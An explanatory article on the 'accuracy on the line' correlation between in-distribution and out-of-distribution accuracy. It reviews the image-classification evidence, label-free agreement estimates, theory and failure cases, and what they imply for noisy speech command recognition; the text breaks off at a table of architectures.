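# Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data in audio and speech recognition?

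## What is the correlation that was found in computer vision?

When many models learn the same task from the same data, their accuracy on new test data of the familiar kind often predicts their accuracy on test data that differ in some way. If the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models fall close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, after *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who documented it in computer vision, mostly for programs that classify photographs. Whether it holds for audio is far less settled. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, call the relation underexplored there, and their experiments on spoken commands are the main direct test. The other evidence is a few comparisons of transcription systems.

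### Two accuracies for one model

A spoken command recogniser takes a short recording, typically a second long, and assigns it one word from a fixed list, such as "yes", "no" or a digit. Suppose a company collects clean recordings, trains a recogniser on some of them and keeps the rest for testing. The share of the test recordings that the recogniser labels correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Suppose the recogniser is then used in a car, where the driver talks over engine and tyre noise. The share of the driver's commands that it labels correctly is an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on test data that differ from the training data, for example in noise, speakers or recording conditions. A model has a separate OOD accuracy for each kind of unfamiliar data it is tested on.

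Baranger and Maison trained 40 networks on clean commands and tested them on clean recordings and on the same recordings with noise mixed in (vehicle and motor sounds, explosions and gunshots). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 5 dB, which means the speech had about three times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and lower values mean noisier recordings. The highest accuracy that any of the networks reached was 97.3% on the clean set and 86.8% on the noisy one.

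Systems that transcribe whole sentences need a different measure, the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Lower is better, and the WER can exceed 100% if a system inserts many words nobody spoke. It also depends on the reference, because people transcribe the same speech differently. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same African American English speech and found a WER of between 10% and 20% when one human version was scored against another.

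### Reading the scatter plot

The finding is easiest to see in a scatter plot where each dot is one trained model, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that was equally accurate on both kinds of data would fall on the line y = x, but most models fall below it. If the dots form a narrow band, a straight line fits them well, and its slope is the OOD gain that accompanies each unit of ID gain. R², which measures how well the line fits, is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

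Miller and colleagues first convert the accuracies on both axes to the probit scale, which has no upper limit. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes would eventually reach that limit. The probit scale replaces each accuracy with the point under the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, which is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The command recognisers' accuracies of 97.3% and 86.8% become 1.93 and 1.12.

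Differences near the top count for more on this scale. The climb from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 probit units and the climb from 95% to 99% covers 0.68, though the first is ten percentage points and the second only four. That is reasonable if one thinks in errors: a model that goes from 95% to 99% has got rid of four mistakes in every five. On the rescaled axes the line has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

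where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a the slope and b the intercept. The rescaling improves the fit without creating it. For two of their image benchmarks Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes. The logit, a similar transformation, does about as well.

### What Miller and colleagues found

Other researchers had rebuilt the test sets of some well-known image benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedure. Models were less accurate on the rebuilt sets, and the drops followed a strikingly regular pattern. It was unclear whether the pattern held beyond rebuilt test sets and one family of neural networks, so Miller and colleagues tested it more widely. For each pair of data sources, they trained models on the first source only, tested every model on both, and plotted the two accuracies. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from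 nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and linear regression on raw pixels to large convolutional networks. They ran about 100,000 evaluations, including tests of models saved partway through training. With few exceptions, each plotted point is a single model, not an average over repeated runs.

The table gives a selection of their results, all on the probit scale.

| Training data | What changes in the shifted test data | Models | R² |
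|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | New photographs, same collection procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, many classes) | New photographs, same collection procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
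| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (estimating an object's position and orientation) | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (animals in camera traps), networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The individual scores in the iWildCam rows have wide error bars because Miller and colleagues used macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, and some species have ten or fewer test photographs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also follow a different line from those trained from scratch, so the figure of 0.881 is the fit within one group. That fit is considerably looser than the fits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

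The kind of model made little difference to the correlation, which surprised people more than any single R² did. On CIFAR-10.2, a linear classifier on raw pixels lies on the same line as a modern convolutional network, though their accuracies differ enormously. Miller and colleagues then varied one thing at a time within three families of model: a linear classifier, a method built on random features, and a ResNet (a standard convolutional network). They changed network depth, learning rate and regularisation over wide ranges. They tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data. They cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. In each of the three experiments the R² was 0.99, and the changes only moved models along the line.

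If this relationship carried over to audio, longer training, a better-tuned network or more recordings of the same kind would each improve a recogniser's accuracy in the car by an amount the line would predict. A larger improvement would put the recogniser above the line, and researchers call its height above the line effective robustness. Training on data from elsewhere sometimes achieves this, as the iWildCam networks suggest. Miller and colleagues found no line on some shifts, such as tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

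### A tight line is not a small gap

An R² of 0.997 means that the points lie very close to the fitted line. It doesn't show that the models are robust, because R² doesn't measure how far the line lies below the diagonal.

On CIFAR-10.2, the line fits almost perfectly, but accuracy still drops. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, refitted the line using neural networks from Miller and colleagues' collection and got a slope of 0.768, an intercept of −0.287 and an R² of 0.999. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.768 and subtracting 0.287 gives 0.976, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Accuracy falls by some 11 points, and the share of wrong answers more than triples. By the same calculation, 90% falls to about 76% and 99% to about 93%, so the gap narrows as models improve but is still there at 99%.

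In the image benchmarks, accuracy on unfamiliar data is predictable from accuracy on familiar data, but much lower. The older theory of learning under shifted data gave no reason to expect this. Its guarantees limit the difference between the two accuracies according to some measure of distance between the data sources. When the sources differ a lot, a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range around its accuracy on familiar data. Under that theory, accuracy should be predictable only when the two accuracies are nearly equal.

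Where the line holds with a positive slope, models rank in roughly the same order on familiar and unfamiliar data, allowing for scatter around the line. A developer can therefore choose the model with the best ID accuracy without collecting any unfamiliar data, but needs to know the line's position to tell whether that model is good enough for the car.

### R² depends on which models are in the plot

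R² has a second weakness, and it bears on every comparison between vision and audio. The number depends on how widely the models differ in ID accuracy, quite apart from how well the line describes any one of them. If v is the variance of the ID accuracies, s the variance of the scatter around the line and a the slope, then

R² = a²v / (a²v + s).

For simplicity, consider an example on ordinary axes where the slope is 1 and models typically miss the line by 0.02, or two percentage points. If their ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, then v is 0.0025, s is 0.0004, and R² is 0.0025/0.0029, or about 0.86. If the models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the line and the scatter stay the same, then v is 0.0001. R² falls to 0.0001/0.0005, or 0.20, even though the line predicts an individual model's OOD accuracy as well as before.

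The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless* shows by simulation that R² falls steadily as random noise grows, even when the true relation is a straight line. It also shows that data following a curve can still produce a high R². R² alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a relation is linear, and one also has to look at the plot.

Miller and colleagues' collection covers a very wide range of accuracy, since it includes linear classifiers on pixels and networks trained on a fiftieth of the data, and this tends to raise R². Ten good speech recognisers within a point or two of each other on the familiar test set could easily show a weak correlation even if they followed the same line. Finite test sets also add scatter. An accuracy of 85% on 2,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so small differences between models may be noise. Some negative results are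 doubtful for the same reasons. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports no strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the worst-served group of examples when the mix of labels from each data source shifts, but its evidence is five runs that differ only in their random seeds, which are too similar to be a fair test of a line.

The strength of the relation is better stated as the typical prediction error in percentage points. Miller and colleagues come close to this when they conjecture that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, any model that simply minimises its error on the in-distribution training data will fall within one percentage point of the curve given by the probit line. This is a strict claim, and its meaning does not depend on which models are plotted.

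### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

The line is hard to use for prediction because drawing it requires labelled OOD data, and anyone who has that data can measure OOD accuracy directly. In the car example, someone would have to listen to the recordings and write down what each driver said.

Baek and colleagues found a way around this, at least for images. They measured agreement, the share of test examples on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. For every pair of models, they plotted agreement on ID data against agreement on OOD data, on probit axes, and compared this with the usual accuracy plot. When the accuracies fell on a line (R² of at least 0.95), the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies didn't fall on a line, neither did the agreements. On the tissue slides, for example, R² was 0.263 for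 accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. They call this pattern "agreement on the line".

In the car example, the company would start the procedure with, say, ten recognisers, a labelled clean test set and many unlabelled recordings from cars.

1. For each of the 45 pairs of recognisers, compute how often the two agree on the clean set and how often they agree on the car recordings.
2. Convert all these shares to probits and fit a line through the 45 points.
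3. Convert each recogniser's clean accuracy to a probit, apply the slope and intercept of that line, and convert back. The result is the estimated accuracy in the car.

If the 45 points do not form a line, the company is warned that the estimates are unreliable. Other label-free methods lack such a check. Baek and colleagues also give a refined version of the method, which uses each model's agreement with the others on the OOD data and needs at least three models.

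On the shifts where agreement falls on a line, the refined version missed the true OOD accuracy by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. On the tissue slides and the camera traps it missed by about 5 points, which was still mostly better than the alternatives. On ImageNet-V2, however, a method based on the models' own confidence was off by only 1.1 points, against 2.1 for the refined version. Among the shifts where agreement falls on a line, the error was largest on CIFAR-10.2, because the agreement line, with a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226, is a little different from the accuracy line. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts about 88% OOD accuracy and the accuracy line predicts 84%. The two lines have R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, so checking how well they fit would not have revealed the problem.

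Simpler methods may be enough when only a ranking is needed. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, reports that agreement alone, without a fitted line, has a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.926 on one shifted image set and 0.979 on another.

Two limits matter for speech. The two lines seem to match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why; for random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, the slopes differ. The models must also make different mistakes. If they all fail on the same noisy recordings in the same way, they still agree with each other, and the estimate is too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports this problem in large pretrained models that are only lightly trained further. Copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data agreed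 too much on OOD data, and the agreement line moved towards the diagonal. Giving each copy a randomly initialised final layer mostly fixed this. In one set of image tests, the average relative error fell from 37% to about 15%, which is still large. Many speech systems now consist of a small classifier on top of a shared pretrained network, so they would probably have the same problem.

No one appears to have tried the method on speech. Baek and colleagues tested images and one reading-comprehension benchmark, and the 2024 follow-up tested images and text. *ALSA* (2025), a more recent label-free estimator that works differently, reports results on images, text and graphs. Baranger and Maison plot only accuracies. The closest work in speech is *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025), which estimates a transcription system's WER without human transcripts. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues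 measure how well the audio and the system's output match in a shared numerical representation, compute further scores with the help of a second, strong recogniser, and train a regression model to predict the WER from both. Their estimates differ from the true values by single digits in absolute terms. But they don't fit a line across models, so they have no equivalent of Baek and colleagues' check.

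The agreement method would need adapting for transcription, because two systems rarely produce the same long sentence word for word and because a WER above 100% has no probit. Command recognition is plain classification, so the method needs no adaptation there. Baranger and Maison's 40 networks per training condition, with their answers on the noisy test sets, would be enough to try it.

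## Why would the two accuracies fall on a line, and what breaks it?

Accuracy on familiar data need not predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. Two recognisers could each label 95% of clean commands correctly, yet only one might still work in a car. To explain why this seldom happens with image classifiers, Miller and colleagues built a toy problem with two classes, bell-shaped data and classifiers that draw a flat boundary between the classes. In this setting, a few steps of algebra show that the two accuracies fall on a line when plotted on probit axes. Several of the known failures correspond to assumptions in that algebra that real data violate.

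### The Gaussian model

Suppose a recogniser has to tell "yes" (y = +1) from "no" (y = −1), speakers say each word equally often, and every recording consists of d measurements. In the familiar data, recordings of "yes" scatter around a point μ and those of "no" around −μ. The scatter follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Let θ stand for the list of weights and ‖θ‖ for its length. Over recordings of "yes", the total has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so it is positive with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Recordings of "no" are the mirror image and give the same probability. Taking the probit undoes Φ and leaves

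Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

A classifier's accuracy therefore depends only on how far its totals for each word lie from zero, relative to their scatter.

The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a displacement of length β in a direction Δ, and multiplies the scatter by γ:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ, σ′ = γσ.

If α is below 1, the two words sound more alike than before. If γ is above 1, recordings of the same word differ more from each other. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the formula gives

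Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the displacement. Without the cosine term this is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ, and it is the same line for every classifier. The cosine term pushes each classifier off the line by its own amount.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. The theorem of Miller and colleagues puts a limit on it. If Δ is random and independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

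|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d),

so classifiers draw closer to the line as d grows.

The table gives the line for two shifts, one in which the classes move closer together (α = 0.7, γ = 1) and one in which the scatter doubles (α = 1, γ = 2).

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, slope 0.7 | OOD accuracy, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
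| 95% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 87.8% |

The cosine term allows less deviation from the line as the number of measurements grows. With the slope of 0.7, β = 0.5 and σ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a 95% chance of an OOD accuracy between 84.5% and 90.1% if there are 100 measurements. With 100,000 measurements, the number Miller and colleagues used in their simulation, the range narrows to between 87.4% and 87.6%. Making the limit hold for a thousand classifiers at once widens it by a factor of about 1.7, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm.

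The algebra also explains why tuning, longer training and extra data of the same kind move models along the line but not off it. All of these change θ, and θ affects OOD accuracy only through ID accuracy. The line also passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so a classifier that guesses on familiar data also guesses on shifted data. The real line for CIFAR-10.2 nearly passes through the guessing point too. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10%, and at 10% ID accuracy the line gives 10.2% OOD accuracy.

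### What the theorem assumes

Miller and colleagues modeled the data as two Gaussian clouds because they wanted the simplest setting that reproduces the pattern. They do not claim that photographs look like this. Their theorem assumes that the classifiers are linear and that the scatter changes by the same factor in every direction. It also assumes that the classifiers' weights come from the familiar data alone, so the displacement Δ has no systematic relation to them.

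Whether the classifier is linear seems to matter least. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover, followed the same line as logistic and ridge regression. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra offer an explanation that does not require a linear classifier. As Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, the line arises when most examples are about as likely to appear in the shifted data as in the familiar data, and a weaker classifier rarely gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. The stronger classifier then gets right nearly everything the weaker one does, plus some extra examples that make up similar shares of both test sets. This explanation suits mild shifts, but it gives no reason to expect a line when the shifted data contain examples that hardly ever occur in the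 familiar data.

### Noise with the wrong shape

Real measurements vary more in some directions than in others. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation is in broad patches of light and dark and little is in fine texture. A covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together, therefore replaces σ². The two accuracies still fall on a line if the shift multiplies all of Σ by a constant, but not if it adds white noise, which is equally strong in every direction.

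For example, suppose a recording has two measurements, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. Classifier A uses only the high-variance measurement, classifier B uses only the low-variance one, and both have 95% ID accuracy. Suppose we then add noise with a total variance of 0.5.

- If the noise is white, each measurement receives 0.25. A falls to about 93% and B to about 63%.
- If the noise has the same proportions as the data, the measurements receive 0.495 and 0.005. Both classifiers fall to about 91%.

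On a scatter plot, the two dots have the same horizontal position, but white noise puts them 30 points apart vertically. B does so badly because it depends on a tiny measurement. It needs a large weight to get a usable total from that measurement, and the weight also multiplies the noise. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, is an effective protection in the Gaussian setting with white noise.

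Miller and colleagues tested the covariance explanation on CIFAR-10. White noise had been one of the corruptions with the worst fit, so they corrupted the test images again with noise that had the same covariance as the images and a similar strength. For the same models, R² was 0.44 with white noise and 0.93 with the matched noise. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, although it comes from one small-image benchmark and 0.93 is well short of the 0.99 for fog. Fog, like white noise, does more than rescale the covariance of a photograph, and the theory does not explain why its trend is so close to a line. The theory also does not explain why every corruption gave a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which Miller and colleagues leave as an open question.

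### Shifts that line up with what a classifier uses

The tissue slides mentioned in the previous section come from the Camelyon17 benchmark, where models decide whether a patch of breast cancer tissue contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the variation significantly but did not remove it.

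The Gaussian formula allows a spread this wide when the displacement Δ is not random relative to the weights. If α and γ are both 1 and the displacement is five times the scatter, a random displacement in 1,000 dimensions has a cosine of about ±0.03 with the weights. A negative cosine of that size lowers accuracy by about 0.16 probits, from 95% to 93%. If the weights point partly against the displacement, with a cosine of −0.33, the loss is about 1.65 probits and accuracy falls to 50%. A network that relied on stain colour might be in that position, while one with the same ID accuracy that relied on cell shape would not. This is an interpretation, since the Camelyon17 experiments do not establish the cause.

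The line may also break because of the test set rather than the classifiers. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so a test set with thousands of patches may contain far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few photographs. Doing this to the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than doing it to the training set. Speech test sets can have the same weakness if they contain many clips from only a few speakers.

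### A curve instead of a line

A network that used stain colour would be relying on a spurious correlation, a clue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of such clues when the training and test sets contain the same kinds of example in different proportions. In one dataset, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so an indoor background counts as evidence for "cat". Typically 90% of the training images belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority group (such as dogs indoors), while in the shifted test set each group made up half.

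They trained 500 models on each dataset, using ordinary training and a wide range of architectures and settings, and plotted accuracy on the majority group against accuracy on the minority group. The points fell on a narrow curve, which they call the moon shape. On the probit scale, the curve stayed bent in three datasets with a spurious correlation but became straight in three others where the minority group was merely rare.

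A controlled experiment with 10,000 images of birds, planes, horses and cars tested whether the spurious clue causes the bend. The task was to tell things that fly from things that move on land, and the misleading clue was whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle. The size of each class and each group stayed fixed, and only the correlation between the clue and the answer changed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. Three training methods designed for shifted data gave a curve of the same shape as ordinary training.

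On some stretches of such a curve, accuracy on the majority group rises while accuracy on the minority group steadily falls. Because the majority group makes up most of the ID test, ID accuracy can still rise while OOD accuracy falls. For example, a model that is right on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority has an ID accuracy of 91.5% and an OOD accuracy of 77.5%. A model with 97% and 50% has an ID accuracy of 92.3%, which is 0.8 points higher, but an OOD accuracy of 73.5%, which is 4 points lower.

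A spurious clue also distorts the label-free estimate based on agreement, because models that rely on the same clue make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues' estimates of OOD accuracy were systematically too high with such a clue, whereas agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly without it. In speech, a rare accent would be harmless by itself, but a set of commands in which one word was recorded mostly with one type of microphone would be harmful.

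### A line that slopes down

Teney and colleagues looked for cases in which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy across models, and found one in Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one image network that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, giving 1,000 models. For almost all of the ten networks, retrained versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and in some cases the pattern was visible only after zooming in. They then trained more versions with an extra penalty that pushes models to use different features. These covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed an obvious downward trend, alongside an upward trend among other models.

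Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported never seeing such a trade-off in a large study, but Teney and colleagues showed how a comparison could miss it. When they kept only the models with ten passes of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical strip, as in the earlier study. Discarding models with less than the best ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it removes the models that would reveal the trade-off.

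Their theoretical explanation needs one measurement that stays reliable and one that becomes unreliable in the shifted data. Suppose the quantity to predict equals the reliable measurement plus random error with variance 1. A second measurement equals that quantity plus noise with variance 0.25 in the familiar data and 9 in the shifted data. A model that uses only the reliable measurement has a mean squared error of 1 on both. The best model for the familiar data gives the reliable measurement a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. Its error is 0.2 on the familiar data and 5.8 on the shifted data. Raising the second measurement's weight from 0 to 0.8 therefore reduces error on the familiar data but increases it on the shifted data.

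In this example, the second measurement becomes noisier in the shifted data but still points the right way. The model that uses it beats the simpler one there as long as the noise variance stays below 1.5. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that benchmarks lack a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies when the non-causal clues either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio in the shifted data.

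Teney and colleagues admit that it is uncertain how often this happens in practice. The clearest trend on Camelyon17 needed a training method built to produce unusual models, but they also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using standard architectures and well-known training methods. They suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with small shifts giving a rising line, larger ones loosening or reversing it, and extreme ones leaving no model that does well. The trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task, because methods that build in extra knowledge about Camelyon17 exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

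### Accuracy on the wrong line

In speech research, "noisy data" can mean recordings with background sound or data with wrong labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, can turn the relation between the two accuracies negative. A set of spoken commands has label noise if, for example, some clips of "no" are labelled "yes". The result does not apply to correctly labelled commands spoken over traffic.

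The relevant features of a wrongly labelled example contradict its label, so a model can fit the example only by giving weight to nuisance features, which are measurements that have no bearing on the task. These weights may barely reduce accuracy on familiar test data, but they cause errors if the nuisance features change in the unfamiliar data.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers, and it starts from two assumptions about the data. A classifier that uses only the signal features could separate the classes perfectly, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. Let n be the number of nuisance features to which the trained classifier gives a non-zero weight, wᵢ the weight on feature i, and νᵢ the average amount by which the shift moves that feature. Three conditions on the trained classifier are then sufficient:

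- Each of the n weights has a size between τ and M.
- The shift pushes the classifier's total downwards on average. Formally, −Σwᵢνᵢ / Σ|wᵢ| is at least some positive number g.
- Every example that the classifier puts in the positive class has a small margin, meaning that its total is at most τ·g·n.

Under these conditions, the shift flips the answer on any such example with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

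Γ = n(τg − C/n)² / (2s²M²).

Here C is the largest positive total, and s measures how much the shift varies in each feature, independently of the others. With n = 100, τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, g = 0.5, C = 2 and s = 1, Γ is 1.125 and the shift flips at least 68% of these answers. If the classifier gives weight to 200 nuisance features, with everything else unchanged, Γ is 4 and the shift flips at least 98%. The theorem requires every margin to be small, but an extension by Sanyal and colleagues requires this for only a share of the examples, and the guaranteed error grows with that share.

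They tested the idea on two image datasets. In the first, a network had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with the colour of the digit as a spurious clue. They trained it until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. On the second dataset, a version of the satellite images with a link between region and label, they trained more than 400 models. The two accuracies were positively correlated when the labels were clean, and negatively correlated when the label noise rate was 0.5 and the models fitted the training set perfectly. When some labels were wrong but the fit was imperfect, for instance because training stopped early, the correlation was still positive but weaker.

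In these experiments, a spurious clue alone did not reverse the relation, and wrong labels reversed it only when the model memorised them. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 a larger training set moves models up the line. A wrong-label rate of 0.5 is extreme, so a few mislabelled clips in a speech collection are unlikely to cause a reversal. A reversal is more plausible in large collections with automatic labels.

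### Do benchmarks show a line because their shifts are mild?

Many image benchmarks show a clean rising line even though spurious clues can reverse the relation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are responsible. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and when those conditions hold, the line disappears. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the line, so they conclude that such datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, though researchers often use them for this.

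Whether this counts against the line depends on its use. A researcher testing whether a new training method removes shortcuts needs a test in which shortcuts fail, so a benchmark with a clean line is a poor choice. If driving changes the sound without reversing any clue that the recogniser uses, the line is a real regularity, and a company can use it to forecast accuracy in cars. But the company has to know in advance, or check, that driving doesn't reverse any of those clues.

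A single average over the shifted data may not be enough to check whether the line holds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models for *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* and used a search method, OODSelect, to find groups of shifted examples on which the line fails. In these groups, which sometimes made up more than half of the standard test set, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives the example of chest X-ray models that improved overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A search for examples on which better models do worse will turn up some by chance, so the finding is most convincing where the examples in a group have something recognisable in common, as these patients do.

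### Training data from elsewhere

The theorem assumes that the weights are learned only from the familiar data. If a model is also trained on other data, that data may include something like the shift, and the weights are then no longer independent of Δ. The cosine term no longer averages out, and a whole group of models can fall above the line.

This may be why the camera-trap networks pretrained on ImageNet fall on a separate line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's many viewpoints taught these networks to cope with camera angles missing from the training traps. That ability would be of little use on the satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, and there the pretrained networks were more accurate but stayed on the ordinary line. The same was true of networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on CIFAR-10. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet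 networks to CIFAR-10 with no further training, the points formed another line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the familiar data and part from the new photographs being harder.

The most striking departures from the line came from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP was new in several ways, including its use of language and the size and contents of its training set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these changes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained some networks on the images with that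 text and others on the same images with class labels. The models trained with text followed roughly the same line as standard ImageNet models. Models trained on a more varied set of web images were robust even when trained without a language model. Experiments with smaller training sets had already ruled out size, which leaves the variety of the training images as the main cause.

If this carries over to speech, training on recordings from other rooms, microphones and speakers, or on recordings with background noise, might move a recogniser to a higher line. That isn't guaranteed, since the extra data helped on the camera-trap images but not on the satellite images.

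### What the theory predicts for sound

Under the covariance argument, speech recognisers that depend heavily on high frequencies should lose much more accuracy in white noise than those that depend on low frequencies, even if both were equally accurate on clean recordings. Most speech energy lies at low frequencies, especially in the vowels, while the hiss that separates "s" from "f" is fainter and higher. White noise has the same energy at every frequency. If speech is 20 dB weaker in a high band than in a low one, white noise that is 10 dB below the speech in the low band is 10 dB above it in the high band. Recognisers that depend on the high band correspond to classifier B in the example above, and those that depend on the low band correspond to classifier A.

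Noise with the average spectrum of speech would weaken every band in proportion. Across a set of recognisers at the same SNR, white noise should therefore disturb the line more than speech-shaped noise does. This prediction is an inference from a linear toy problem and one experiment on small photographs, so it needs a test in audio before anyone relies on it. A test could score a varied set of recognisers on clean recordings and on two noisy copies of them, one with each kind of noise, and compare how far the points scatter around each fitted line. The comparison should use the typical error in percentage points as well as R², because the two kinds of noise may produce lines with different slopes.

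The prediction covers only the scatter around the line, not the average loss of accuracy. Speech-shaped noise may well lower accuracy more on average than white noise, because it is strongest at the frequencies where speech is strongest. In the numerical example, classifier A did slightly worse under matched noise than under white noise.

Most recognisers also use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band instead of the raw sound, which changes the effect of added noise. A quiet band rises to the level of the noise and loses its detail, while a loud band hardly changes. The Gaussian model requires noise to add equally in every direction, which is no longer true here, though quiet bands are still affected most. Engine and tyre noise is strongest at low frequencies, so noise in a car should be closer to speech-shaped noise than to white noise.

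## Does the correlation hold for spoken command recognition?

If the covariance argument carries over to sound, recognisers tested in engine noise should fall fairly close to a line. The closest test of this is Baranger and Maison's set of 40 command recognisers, whose clean and noisy accuracy rose together with an R² of 0.71. That correlation is weaker than for every image shift in the first table above, except camera traps with networks trained from scratch.

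### Forty networks and one training recipe

The networks learned from Google Speech Commands, about 25 hours of one-second clips in which volunteers say one of 35 words. As Warden explains in *Speech Commands* (2018), Google built the collection for small models that detect a single word and rarely mistake background noise or other speech for it. The experimenters added nothing to the "clean" clips, but the original recordings range from clear to fairly noisy, so even a network trained only on these clips learns from some imperfect audio.

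Baranger and Maison used five architectures and changed the width and depth of each.

| Architecture | How it processes a clip | Versions |
|---|---|---|
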